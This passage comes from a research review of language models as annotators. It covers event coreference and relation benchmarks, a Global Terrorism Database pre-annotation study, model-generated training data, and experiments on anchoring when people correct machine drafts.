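Small models trained on the contracts did far better, with 98.9 on mentions and 57.5 on links. The 98.9 is surprisingly high, since two people with a kappa of 0.80 would have an F1 of only about 82 with each other, given how common event mentions are in these texts. Contracts share a lot of standard wording, so the training data may contain many near-copies of the test sentences.

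GPT-4 found only about 7% of the links, and only about 7% of the links it gave were correct. It did even worse within sections (3.3) than across them (8.6), so long distances do not explain its poor results. Llama-3.1 instead began with some reasonable clusters, then put nearly everything else into a single large one. False links made up 84% of its link errors, compared with 52% of GPT-4's.

B-cubed does not reveal such failures here, as on ECB+. Only about 11% of the mentions corefer with any other, so an annotator who never linked anything would score about 96. That is slightly higher than the trained model's 95.6 and above GPT-4's 92.9.

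In practice a model must find the mentions itself before linking them. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way, its score on links fell from 7.0 to 1.8.

### Relations among events

Besides coreference, an annotator of event relations may have to decide which of two events came first, whether one caused the other, or whether one is part of the other. *Are LLMs Good Annotators for Discourse-level Event Relation Extraction?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 on all four relations in long documents. Both did much worse than a smaller model trained on the task. They invented event mentions, missed links between distant events and struggled where events were densely packed. Their answers also broke transitivity, so answers about different pairs of events contradicted each other.

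Contradictions can arise with as few as three events. Suppose a report mentions a fire, an evacuation and a minister's visit, and a model answers one question about each pair:

1. The fire came before the evacuation.
2. The evacuation came before the visit.
3. The visit came before the fire.

A model that judges the order of event mentions one pair at a time can give three answers that are each possible but cannot all be true. If the possible answers for each pair are "before", "after" and "same event", three mentions have 27 combinations of answers, and only 13 of them describe a possible sequence. A contract with 232 event mentions contains about two million sets of three, so the model has many opportunities to contradict itself.

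A program can find contradictions, but it can't always tell which answer is wrong, and it misses errors that don't create a contradiction. For example, if the true order is fire, evacuation, visit, and the model puts the evacuation before the fire, its three answers are still consistent.

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 are long out of date. For coreference, the CRAC systems show how much has changed:

- **Invented mentions.** LatticeNLP matches its output to the original text word by word and discards anything the model added. Bourgois and colleagues found that badly corrupted output was rare even in their small model, and cleaning it up during annotation improved the average score by only 0.01 points.
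- **Broken transitivity.** The systems give each mention a cluster number instead of judging pairs. Two mentions with the same number corefer, so contradictions are impossible. A different problem takes their place. A model that can no longer see an earlier cluster may reuse its number for someone new, which merges two people into one. LatticeNLP renumbers the visible clusters at each step to prevent this, which raised the small model's score by 0.4 points.
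- **Distant links.** LatticeNLP did well on the longest documents, as described above, while UWB did not.

This progress came from task training and software that controls the output, so a project that only prompts a model may still have the older problems. The LegalCore results suggest this is true for GPT-4 and other models of its time. Cluster numbers also don't help with causes or the order of events, so a project still has to check those answers against each other.

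### Inability and unfamiliarity with the codebook

A low benchmark score can mean that a model doesn't understand the text, or that it understands the text but doesn't know what the annotators chose to mark. The French datasets show how large the second effect can be. Suppose an annotator applies Democrat's rules without error but is scored against LitBank's. If LitBank's mentions are a subset of Democrat's, the annotator will find all of them but mark about twice as many as the reference contains. Recall will be 1, precision about 0.49 and F1 about 0.65.

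Giving a model more information about the codebook can help show whether its errors come from not knowing the annotation rules or from a real weakness at the task. In LegalCore, a single example raised GPT-4's recall on event mentions from 39% to 80%. GPT-4 could evidently recognise the events but didn't know that the annotators had marked about one word in ten. The same kind of help did almost nothing for links, which suggests a real weakness, or at least difficulty producing all the clusters of a long contract in one answer.

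Models sometimes fail to follow a rule that is in their prompt. In the translation study, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The guidelines said to give a score of zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety. People did so consistently, with an alpha above 0.90. The models gave these translations high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate, and the models' alpha with people was negative. Knowing the codebook better would probably not have been enough, unless the models had overlooked the rule in a long prompt.

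Training on a dataset teaches a model the codebook and also improves its general ability at the task, so we can't tell from a higher score which of the two the model lacked. Bourgois and colleagues trained their small model further on each dataset separately, which raised its average score from 54.4 to 61.4. The same amount of further training on all the datasets together raised it to 60.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training on each dataset separately. On the French LitBank data, joint training did slightly better than separate training. A new annotation project also has few or no labels to train on, so its starting point is closer to Landcore's than to LatticeNLP's.

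Errors in the reference labels can also lower scores. All the systems did badly on Latin in CRAC 2026, where the baseline scored 6.8. The organisers later discovered that their conversion software had dropped some of the coreference annotations. With those restored, the baseline scored 37 in a preliminary test.

### Types of error

The table lists the main errors in span and structured tasks. There is less evidence about people's errors, because most benchmarks treat one set of human labels as correct.

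| Error | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unit | In CRAC 2026, LatticeNLP missed 19% of mentions and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 46%. | Two annotators had a kappa of 0.80 on event mentions in contracts, which reflects both missed and extra mentions. |
| Wrong boundary | With the simple translation codebook, F1 was about 0.31 for any overlap but 0.17 for characters. | F1 was 0.45 for any overlap and 0.43 for characters. |
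| Wrong type | Kasner and colleagues found that models often gave a real problem the wrong category. | 16% of the crowdworkers' annotations had the wrong category. |
| Wrong link | In contracts, about 93% of GPT-4's links were wrong. On pairs of news events, it overused "Identity". | Kappa was 0.70 to 0.75 on links in contracts. On pairs of news events, trained annotators missed more true links than GPT-4 but added fewer false ones. |
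| Inconsistent structure | GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 contradicted themselves across pairs. Later systems could reuse a cluster number for a new person or thing. | There is little evidence. Annotators who link each mention to an earlier one, as in LegalCore, cannot produce contradictory clusters. |
| Invented unit | GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 made up event mentions. Newer models marked problems that did not exist. | 29% of the crowdworkers' annotations were incorrect, but people who select text on a screen cannot invent the words. |

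Some errors are also easier to catch than others. Software can detect an invented quotation or a contradiction without the correct labels, but someone has to reread the text to find a missed mention, because nothing in the output shows that it is missing.

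## A case study of a working event database

Benchmarks usually test one step of event annotation at a time, but a database project runs all the steps in sequence. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models within such a sequence, using documents and annotators from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD).

START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains the GTD, which contains more than 200,000 records of attacks around the world since 1970. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project lost its funding for data collection after covering part of 2021, and START is still seeking money to resume. The published data end in 2020, while the articles in the experiment date from February 2022.

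### From news articles to incident records

START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) describes how staff collect the data. Software uses keywords to select about 400,000 news articles a month from the more than one million published each day. Other programs remove duplicates and identify the articles most likely to be relevant. Staff then read between 8,000 and 16,000 articles a month.

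The annotators first group the articles by incident, and Gu and colleagues call each group an event set. This grouping is a form of cross-document event coreference that links whole documents instead of mentions. The annotators then read each event set and fill in the event's arguments, which the GTD calls variables. The study used nine: country, location, target, perpetrator, general type of attack, general type of weapon, specific weapon, number killed and number wounded.

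An incident in Canada shows why the grouping matters. One document reports that about 20 people, some with axes, caused injuries in Houston, British Columbia. Another reports that "far-left anti-pipeline extremists" attacked a drill pad site off the Marten Forest Service Road. The two descriptions have almost no words in common, but an annotator needs both to complete the record because the first gives the weapon and the second gives the perpetrator and target.

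The codebook also defines what counts as one incident. Attacks are a single incident if they happen at the same time and place, and separate incidents otherwise. Four truck bombs that explode almost at once in different parts of a city are therefore four incidents. An attack in which militants shoot the guards at a refinery and then blow it up is one incident.

The GTD's annotators were much better prepared than those in most of the earlier comparisons. All had at least a master's degree, and everyone on the team has a background in terrorism or political violence. New staff attend about eight hours of presentations, then spend an estimated 25 to 40 hours practising on real documents with feedback from a supervisor.

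### Grouping documents by incident

Experts reviewed 500 documents and sorted them into 371 event sets. Gu and colleagues compared the results of several automatic methods with these reference sets.

The baseline was tf-idf, which the GTD's system uses to show annotators similar documents. Tf-idf rates two documents as similar if they share words that are rare in the rest of the collection.

In pairwise classification, GPT-4o-mini read two documents and decided whether they described the same incident. Many of the documents were digests, which summarise several unrelated events. In a second version, the model first split each document into blocks of text, one per incident.

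Embedding similarity groups documents without requiring a decision from a language model. A program converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and documents with similar meanings get similar numbers. A document joined a group if its similarity to any member exceeded 0.859, a threshold the researchers had chosen using other documents.

The last method, k-LLMmeans, is a variant of k-means from *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025). K-means divides documents into a fixed number of groups by assigning each document to the group with the nearest centre, recalculating each centre as the average of its documents' embeddings, and repeating. At a summary step in k-LLMmeans, a language model summarises documents from the group, and the embedding of that summary becomes the new centre. Gu and colleagues ran 120 rounds with five summary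 steps.

To score each method, they paired every expert set with at most one of the method's groups, as CEAF does, choosing the pairs that gave the best average F1. The last column of the table shows how many expert sets each method reproduced exactly.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact sets, out of 371 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tf-idf | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 66 |
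| Pairwise classification | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 105 |
| Pairwise classification with splitting | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 203 |
| k-LLMmeans, OpenAI embeddings | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 85 |
| k-LLMmeans, Gemini embeddings | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 60 |
| k-LLMmeans, ModernBERT embeddings | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 15 |
| k-LLMmeans, DistilBERT embeddings | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 7 |

Splitting the digests nearly doubled the number of exact sets, from 105 to 203. The best method still got 168 sets, or 45%, at least partly wrong.

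The size of the event sets helps explain why splitting matters so much. An event has 2.95 documents on average. If that holds for the 371 expert sets, they contain about 1,090 document assignments in total. There are only 500 documents, so each document would belong to about two sets on average. K-means puts each document in only one group, so it would miss more than half of these assignments even if every assignment it made were correct.

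Gu and colleagues split documents only when testing pairwise classification, so their results don't show that pairwise classification is the best method. On whole documents, embedding similarity had an F1 of 0.59, against 0.35 for pairwise classification. Embedding similarity might have beaten the top result if they had split the documents first.

They chose pairwise classification with splitting for the next step because it had the highest recall. An annotator can discard an irrelevant article but may never find out about a missing one. The abstract describes the model's recall as seven times that of tf-idf (0.66 against 0.09). The ratio is so large mainly because tf-idf scored very low on a task it isn't used for in the GTD, where it only suggests documents and a person decides.

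Some of the errors probably come from the prompt, which only asked whether two articles described "the same incident". Two reports that each cover all four truck bombs describe the same incident in the ordinary sense, but the codebook requires four event sets, and the prompt didn't include that rule.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Pairwise classification quickly requires a lot of computation, since the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of documents. The 500 documents form 124,750 pairs. The 8,000 to 16,000 articles that GTD staff read each month would form between 32 million and 128 million. The program makes fewer comparisons than this because it doesn't compare documents that it has already placed in a set, but the growth is still quadratic.

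K-LLMmeans cost less than a third as much as pairwise classification. It was more accurate only when compared with pairwise classification without splitting, and only with the OpenAI embeddings, though Gu and colleagues call it more accurate. Even in that comparison, the difference in F1 was just 0.03, and k-LLMmeans reproduced fewer sets exactly. The cost calculation includes 371 summaries per step, so the researchers evidently set the number of groups to match the experts' total. This gave k-LLMmeans an advantage, because a real project would not know that total in advance.

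The summaries may introduce errors of their own. One set of reports concerned an attack by the Baloch Liberation Army on a military headquarters in Panjgur, Pakistan. In an early summary, the attack began on a Wednesday night, but a later one dated it to 10 February, a Thursday. The summaries also described the Baloch Liberation Army's earlier attacks on Chinese targets, so reports of those attacks could end up in the wrong set.

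A compromise that takes less computation is to use tf-idf to discard unlikely pairs and compare only the rest, as Gu and colleagues suggest for embeddings. This filter could miss pairs like the two reports from British Columbia, whose wording hardly overlaps.

### Filling in the nine variables

For the second step, experts coded the nine variables for 212 event sets, with and without suggestions from GPT-4o-mini. Some event sets came from the experts, some from the model, and some were "consensus" sets that both had produced. This mix let the researchers see how grouping mistakes affected the coding.

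Suggestions reduced coding time by 25%, and experts were faster with them on all three kinds of set. They were fastest on the consensus sets and slowest on the experts' own sets. They spent less time on the model's sets partly because many of those were invalid. The saving applies only to filling in variables. If this took half of a project's time, the whole project would take about an eighth less time.

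Experts adopted 60% of the suggestions according to the abstract, and two thirds according to the main text. They used the suggested country 92% of the time but the suggested location only 40%. A country has a clear definition, whereas a location could be anything from a broad region to a particular building. These figures measure how useful the suggestions were, which is related to accuracy but not the same, because an expert may accept a wrong value without checking it or replace a correct one with a more precise description.

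Gu and colleagues measured agreement between answers in three ways. The strictest required the same text apart from punctuation, capitals and spacing. The other two, BEM and PEDANTS, are programs that also accept differently worded answers if they are similar enough.

On the strict measure, people and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 55% of the variables on average, which was not significantly different from how often people agreed with each other. The researchers conclude that the model's suggestions are nearly as useful as a person's answers. Agreement on country alone was 89%.

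The 55% figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, it is the rate at which experts agreed with the model without seeing its answers. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues say they calculated human–model agreement by comparing people who had seen the model's suggestions with people who had not. If the appendix is right, one side of the comparison consists of answers that people had checked and corrected, so the figure is little evidence of how well the model performs alone.

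A direct comparison of eight other models with the experts gave lower figures. Seven of them matched the experts exactly on 39 to 43% of the variables, and Mixtral 8x7B on 28%. The comparison did not include GPT-4o-mini, and slightly different items or matching rules may account for some of the gap. But about 40% is a more cautious estimate of how often a model working alone would match an expert.

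Agreement also rose when annotators could see suggestions, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that the suggestions help. They acknowledge that people tend to rely too much on machine suggestions. If two annotators accept the same suggestion, they will agree whether or not it is correct.

Suppose two people working alone agree on the locations of half the incidents. They then see the same suggestions and both accept them for the same 40% of incidents. If they still agree on half of the remaining 60%, their agreement rises from 50% to 70%, even if neither has become more accurate.

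The risk is greatest for the event sets that the model created, where suggestions seemed to help agreement most. If a set mixes reports of two attacks, it has no single correct location or death toll. A shared suggestion may lead both annotators to choose the same attack, which raises agreement without fixing the set. A better test would compare both groups' answers with reference labels from experts who had seen no suggestions.

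### Values that the sources don't give

News reports often leave out some of the nine variables. The correct answer for a missing variable was "NA" (not available), as the prompt specified. GPT-4 never chose "Cannot-Decide" in the earlier test on pairs of events. The models here sometimes answered "NA", but far less often than they should have.

The experts had marked 726 of 2,862 values (about 25%) as not available. The table gives the recall and precision of eight models in identifying these missing values. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of each model's filled-in values that the experts had marked as not available.

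| Model | Recall for "NA" | Precision for "NA" | Filled-in values that experts marked "NA" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.43 | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 | 0.51 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 21% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.25 | 0.52 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.24 | 0.44 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.20 | 0.53 | 22% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.03 | 0.62 | 25% |

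Claude Sonnet 4, for example, correctly marked 193 of the missing values as missing and filled in the other 533. A model that never abstained would have had 25% in the last column, so these models' abstentions reduced the problem only slightly.

Encouraging the models to abstain more often might not help much, because the experts had recorded a value in about half the cases where the models answered "NA". Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often and identified the most missing values, but it answered "NA" for 377 values that the experts had recorded.

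Gu and colleagues describe the filled-in values as hallucinations, but some may have other explanations, and the counts don't separate these from pure invention. If a report doesn't mention deaths, a model might answer "0" where an expert writes "not available". Staff following the codebook also leave the death toll blank if the reports are too vague, so a model might give a rough figure that an expert deliberately left out. And since the attacks took place in 2022, a model could have reproduced a true detail from its training data that wasn't in the documents.

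Any value the model suggests without support in the sources causes trouble in a database, because users expect every value to come from the sources and can't tell an unsupported number from one that has been checked. An expert reviewing the suggestions would have to search every document in the set to confirm that a detail is absent, which takes longer than confirming one that is there. A program could help by requiring the model to quote the passage that supports each value and rejecting any quotation that doesn't appear in the documents.

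### Old figures, digests and unwritten rules

In other errors, the information was present but the model chose the wrong part of it. An early report of one attack said that five people were injured, and a later one said that at least eight were wounded. Models struggled to tell which figure was current, as did people without enough training.

When sources give different figures, staff following the codebook normally use the most recent source, unless it is of doubtful quality or relies on the attackers' own claims. If several sources are equally recent, or staff doubt the latest one, they use the figure that most sources give. If there is no majority, they generally use the lowest. A count of five or eight injuries could therefore be right or wrong depending on the newspapers' dates and reliability.

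When a source gives one total for several linked attacks, the codebook requires staff to divide it among the attacks. If a model instead copied a total of 12 deaths into the records of three attacks, the database would show 36 deaths.

Digests also caused errors in this step. When one document described several attacks, GPT-4o-mini sometimes took values from the wrong attack. These values could be accurate quotations from the source, so checking that a value appears somewhere in the documents would not catch the error.

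The documents about an attack in Myanmar mentioned both the area "Pale, Sagaing" and the more specific "Einmahti village". The model chose the area, while the experts chose the village. The GTD requires the most specific location available, but the basic prompt contained only a general question about the location.

The attack types follow rules that a reader could not guess. When more than one type fits, annotators choose the one that ranks highest in a fixed order, with assassination above bombing and bombing above armed assault. If attackers kill a government minister with a bomb, the correct label is "assassination". The models did not follow this order and used "bombing" and "armed assault" too often. A researcher who relied on their labels would undercount assassinations, and adding more articles would not correct the error.

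Annotators can't settle every case by the order alone. Killing a police officer counts as an armed assault unless the attackers singled out a particularly prominent officer. Attacks on property can also require judgment, because annotators have to decide whether a building was the main target.

### What definitions and larger models changed

Gu and colleagues also added a short definition of each variable to the prompt. Accuracy, measured by BEM and PEDANTS, rose significantly for six of the nine variables: location, target, perpetrator, general attack type, specific weapon and number wounded. They did not report a significant gain for country, which had little room for improvement, or for general weapon type or number killed.

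The definitions were much shorter than the codebook. The location definition calls for the most specific place, such as a village, which should prevent the error in Myanmar. The attack type definition lists the categories but doesn't explain their order, and the definition for the number wounded doesn't cover conflicting reports. Results for these two variables improved anyway, so the full rules might help more, although models can fail to follow a written rule, as the translation benchmark showed.

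Gu and colleagues used a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini as the main model in both steps because it was cheap and easy for social scientists to use. In their comparison, none of the eight models in the table above was significantly better, though all nine models are now old.

Larger models did no better, but this is limited evidence about what they can do, because they all received only the basic instructions, without worked examples. A model can't follow a convention that the prompt leaves out, so if many of the remaining errors come from missing conventions, a stronger model will make most of them too. The published grouping results also cover only GPT-4o-mini. A fairer test of current models would give them the full codebook and each article's publication date, then evaluate the grouping and the variables again.

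GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 on the Gun Violence Corpus, a benchmark with six event types. On the GTD documents, a real collection, its best F1 for grouping was 0.63, and it reached that only after splitting the digests. The scores measure different tasks, so the size of the drop means little, but a project that had looked only at the benchmark score would have expected too much.

### Using a model to write training data

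In *Is a Large Language Model a Good Annotator for Event Extraction?*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) reported a success with model annotation that seems to conflict with these results. They first had GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and PaLM extract events from sentences in the ACE 2005 collection. To get an event right, a model had to mark its trigger, the word that expresses the event, and choose the correct type from 33. GPT-4 had an F1 of 9.7 without examples and 39.1 with one example of each type. Smaller models trained on the collection scored between 66 and 71.

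Some of GPT-4's errors were minor. For example, it marked "divorce case" where the reference had only "divorce", and exact matching counted this as a complete miss. But even when the researchers ignored the trigger and scored only the event type, GPT-4's F1 was 56.7.

They then gave GPT-4 a labelled sentence from the collection, such as one about a man acquitted of murder and fraud, and asked it to write and label a new sentence with the same type of event. GPT-4 wrote that Judge Smith had acquitted Jane Doe of embezzlement in New York City, and labelled the defendant, judge and place. The researchers added 111 such examples, mostly for event types with few human-labelled sentences, and retrained five smaller models.

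All five got better at finding events, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. When they had to find the triggers themselves, they also improved at finding arguments, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. When they received the correct triggers, four improved and one got slightly worse. On MAVEN, a larger collection, examples from the two weaker language models made almost no difference. In the one result Chen and colleagues quote, the score rose from 67.99 to 68.04.

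These gains show that GPT-4 could write useful examples, which is easier than labelling someone else's text. GPT-4 started with the event type and could write a sentence to fit it, whereas a GTD annotator starts with the text and has to work out what happened, often from several conflicting documents.

Chen and colleagues also measured success differently, by checking whether the examples improved another model's score against human labels. Training data can do this even if some of it is wrong or incomplete. They found that the examples were sometimes incomplete. If a generated sentence described two events, GPT-4 tended to label only the type it had been asked for. Such omissions matter more in a database, where each missed event is a missing record.

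A model that writes the text itself can also avoid missing values. In the original sentence about the acquittal, the judge and place were marked "None". GPT-4 included both in the sentence it wrote, and neither value could be wrong because GPT-4 had invented the event.

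## Experiments in which people correct machine annotations

In the terrorism database experiment, experts filled in event records 25% faster when they could see suggestions from GPT-4o-mini. Many projects now work this way, with a model drafting the annotations (the pre-annotation) and a person accepting, changing or deleting each one. The draft may save time and remind people of things they would have missed, but it may also bias them towards the machine's answer. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, even if the number is irrelevant.

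### Measuring time, quality and anchoring

Annotators speed up with practice, and some texts take longer than others. In a fair test of how pre-annotations affect annotation time, each person therefore annotates some texts with them and some without, the order of the two conditions varies, and the groups swap texts so that each text is annotated both ways.

The reference labels used to test the quality of corrected annotations should come from people who never saw the machine's output. If the reference labels began as a machine draft, any mistake the reviewers overlooked will count as correct. Another option is to show judges two versions without telling them which one started from a machine draft.

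Researchers can detect anchoring by comparing labels from people who saw machine suggestions with labels from other people who annotated the same texts from scratch. If the first set is closer to the machine's output, the suggestions changed people's answers. Those changes may have improved the labels, so researchers also need to measure label quality.

As with the terrorism database, agreement between annotators can't replace these tests, because people who see the same suggestion may both accept its mistakes. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1993 experiment in which annotators labelled words by part of speech. They agreed on 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The program's output may have prevented careless slips or led annotators to make the same errors, and we can't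 tell which from the percentages.

### Frames in Brazilian television news

Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, tested pre-annotation on FrameNet, a scheme for recording what kind of situation a word describes. Each kind of situation is a frame, and its participants and attributes are frame elements. In "The minister arrived at noon", the word "arrived" brings up a frame in which someone reaches a destination. The destination is a required element but is missing from the sentence, so the annotator records it as unexpressed.

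The texts were 12 documents (311 sentences) from television news in Brazilian Portuguese. The draft annotations came from LOME, which had been trained on 18,170 sentences with FrameNet annotations and is not a prompted chatbot. It is built on XLM-R, an encoder (a language model that converts text into numbers for other software to classify). Five annotators with some FrameNet experience each annotated about 60 sentences by hand, then corrected LOME's output on a different set.

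| | People alone | LOME alone | People correcting LOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique frames per document | 67.9 | 52.7 | 80.9 |
| Unique frames per annotated sentence | 3.80 | 2.50 | 3.74 |
| Required elements present | 95.8% | 34.2% | 90.7% |
| Minutes per sentence | 14.96 | not compared | 12.97 |

LOME missed most of the required elements, mainly because it must attach each element to a span of text and an unexpressed element has no span. People added most of the missing elements.

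Belcavello and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation led to a greater variety of frames, but the counts for individual documents suggest that it did so by increasing how much of the text people annotated. Across the 12 documents, the corrected versions had a total of 156 more unique frames than the manual ones, and 143 of these came from three documents. In those three, people working by hand had annotated far fewer sentences (3 instead of 20 in one case). There is little sign that pre-annotation helped people find more frames in the sentences they would have annotated anyway.

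Pre-annotations saved an average of two minutes per sentence, or 13%, but the effect varied widely between documents. On one document the time fell from 19.2 minutes per sentence to 3.2, and on another it rose from 26.9 to 38.1. People were slower with pre-annotations on seven of the 12 documents, although on one of these the difference was under a second. Without the document with the largest saving, the average saving would be 0.7 minutes.

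Some of the time saved may also have come from less thorough work. The corrected version contained a smaller share of the required elements than the manual one on four of the five documents where correcting was faster, but on only one of the seven where it was slower. Different people produced the two versions of each document, so a fast but less careful annotator could produce the same pattern. All the manual work came first, so practice alone could explain a saving of this size.

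People accepted 6.6% of the annotations unchanged, edited 65.5%, deleted 19.7% and added the rest themselves. An annotation would count as edited even if the annotator accepted LOME's frame without much thought and then added an unexpressed element, so the high share of edits doesn't necessarily mean that people made up their own minds.

Belcavello and colleagues also measured how similar the versions were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The corrected version scored 0.78 against LOME's output and 0.75 against the manual version, while the manual version scored 0.63 against LOME's output. They take this as a sign that the corrected version still reflects human judgement. This is hard to confirm, because the experiment had no second manual version to show how similar two people's annotations would normally be.

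### How good the draft has to be

An older FrameNet experiment was better designed to separate these effects. In *Assessing the benefits of partial automatic pre-labeling for frame-semantic annotation*, Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder (2009) had six annotators, including themselves, label 360 sentences, each containing one of six verbs, such as "rush" or "look". Each person labeled 120 sentences from scratch, 120 with drafts from a program called Shalmaneser, and 120 with drafts made by adding some errors to the reference labels. The order of the conditions varied between groups. The drafts covered only the choice of frame, and people added all the frame elements themselves. The table gives averages, with F1 for frames as a percentage.

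| Draft | F1 of the draft | F1 after people finished | Minutes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.4 | 107.5 |
| Shalmaneser | 66.7 | 89.1 | 104.5 |
| Reference labels with errors added | 91.0 | 92.2 | 95.0 |

The differences in time were not significant. Nearly everyone was slowest on their first batch, and with six people the researchers could not separate the effect of practice from that of the drafts. Deciding which frame is right takes much more effort than choosing it from a menu, and people had to make that decision in every condition. Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder (2012), in *Is it worth the effort?*, again found that quality improved but that the time saving was not conclusive.

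All six people did better with the good drafts than from scratch. But someone who changed nothing in those drafts would have scored 91.0, also above the average for people working from scratch, so this doesn't show that they were checking carefully. The results with Shalmaneser are much better evidence of independent judgement. Its drafts were poor, yet people corrected most of the errors and were about as accurate as they were without a draft. The same frames were difficult for people in all three conditions, and they differed from the frames that were difficult for Shalmaneser.

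However, these errors were fairly easy to catch, because each verb had between two and six possible frames and the annotators had practised on the same six verbs the week before. Belcavello's annotators, by contrast, had to choose from a database of 1,429 frames.

Other studies have found that people do work faster with a decent draft. *GiesKaNe* (2025), a paper about building a collection of grammatically annotated texts, cites one in which drafts that were at least 70% accurate made annotators 25 to 35% faster and 5 to 7% more accurate. In another, on Old East Slavic, drafts saved experienced annotators 6 to 17% of their time and inexperienced ones 15 to 32%.

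### Anchoring on a parser

The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from Berzak's experiment, which used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Annotators marked each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the grammatical relation between the two. The experiment also used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which are programs that produce the same kind of annotation.

Five students did the work. They had trained for two months and then spent five months annotating similar texts. For each sentence, the researchers assigned them at random to five jobs:

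1. One student annotated the sentence from scratch.
2. A second reviewed the first student's work.
3. A third reviewed Turbo's output.
4. A fourth reviewed RBG's output.
5. The fifth judged the differences between the three finished versions.

The reviewers were not told whether a person or a parser had made the annotations, and the judge did not know where each version came from. The table shows how often each parser got both the dependency and the relation right, measured against each finished version.

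| Reference labels | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed human annotations | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Reviewed Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Reviewed RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human reference, but each appeared better than the other when reviewers had made the reference by correcting its output. Each parser also scored higher against the reference based on the other parser's output than against the human one, because the parsers shared some mistakes that reviewers left uncorrected. A researcher who used such corrected labels to compare systems would overestimate both and might rank the wrong one higher.

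The judges preferred the human version in 57 to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of annotation. This comparison slightly favours the human version, because two people had worked on it and only one on each of the others. The extra person can't explain why the parsers changed places in the ranking.

The harm was concentrated in annotations on which the parsers differed. Judges preferred the human alternative 74 to 85% of the time when a reviewer had approved an annotation that only one parser proposed, but only 52 to 58% of the time when both parsers had proposed it. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest showing people a draft only where several parsers agree and having them annotate the rest from scratch.

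### Suggestions from prompted language models

Large language models can draft annotations without training on the task, and recent experiments have tested this on structured tasks. In *AnnoABSA*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 3 27B to help annotate restaurant reviews. For "The soup was cold", an annotator would link the target (soup), its category (food quality), the opinion (cold) and whether the opinion is positive or negative. The prompt included the ten most similar sentences that people had already annotated, so the model's examples improved as the work went on.

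Eight graduate students with experience of this kind of annotation each labeled 50 sentences with suggestions and 50 without, on separate days and in varied order. Suggestions cut the average time by 30.5%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. This is good evidence that suggestions save time, at least for short texts and small batches, but the experiment did not measure whether the labels got better or worse.

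In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), GPT-4 marked possible errors in English-to-German translations before professional translators checked them. GPT-4's help reduced the time per segment only from 58 to 52 seconds, but it raised the number of errors the translators marked from 0.45 to 1.63 per segment. GPT-4 alone marked 1.51.

The unaided translators were probably missing real errors, so these figures are weaker evidence of anchoring than they appear. The researchers had inserted obvious mistakes into some translations, such as a phrase about squirrels in a sentence about a meeting, and made sure that GPT-4's marks didn't cover them. Unaided translators marked 56% of these mistakes and assisted translators marked 71%. The assisted translators would not have done better on these unmarked mistakes if they had stopped reading carefully.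 But such absurd mistakes are easier to notice than subtle mistranslations, so the test doesn't show that translators rejected GPT-4's doubtful marks.

The results also showed a sign of the bias that Berzak had found with parsers. The assisted translators ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first, and it also came first by GPT-4's own marks. Zouhar and colleagues warn that the model making the suggestions may favour systems built on it.

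Some projects report larger savings:

- **Biomedical texts.** In *A Domain-Specific Curated Benchmark for Entity and Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026), marking the mentions in a document took about 30 minutes by hand and 10 to 15 with a draft.
- **Children's stories and other narratives.** *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) puts the saving at 65%. Categories with explicit wording, such as time expressions, suited the models, but people had to check closely whether a passage described a character's goal or an attempt to reach it.
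- **Medieval Latin.** In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the time per sentence fell from 2.57 to 0.50 minutes over nine rounds, as the share of words needing correction dropped from 54% to between 14 and 18%.

The Latin figures reflect both better drafts and an annotator's growing experience, and the biomedical figures come from a project reporting on its own work, so neither set is as reliable as a controlled comparison.

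### When several answers are plausible

Suggestions influenced annotators much more in an experiment on subjective labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

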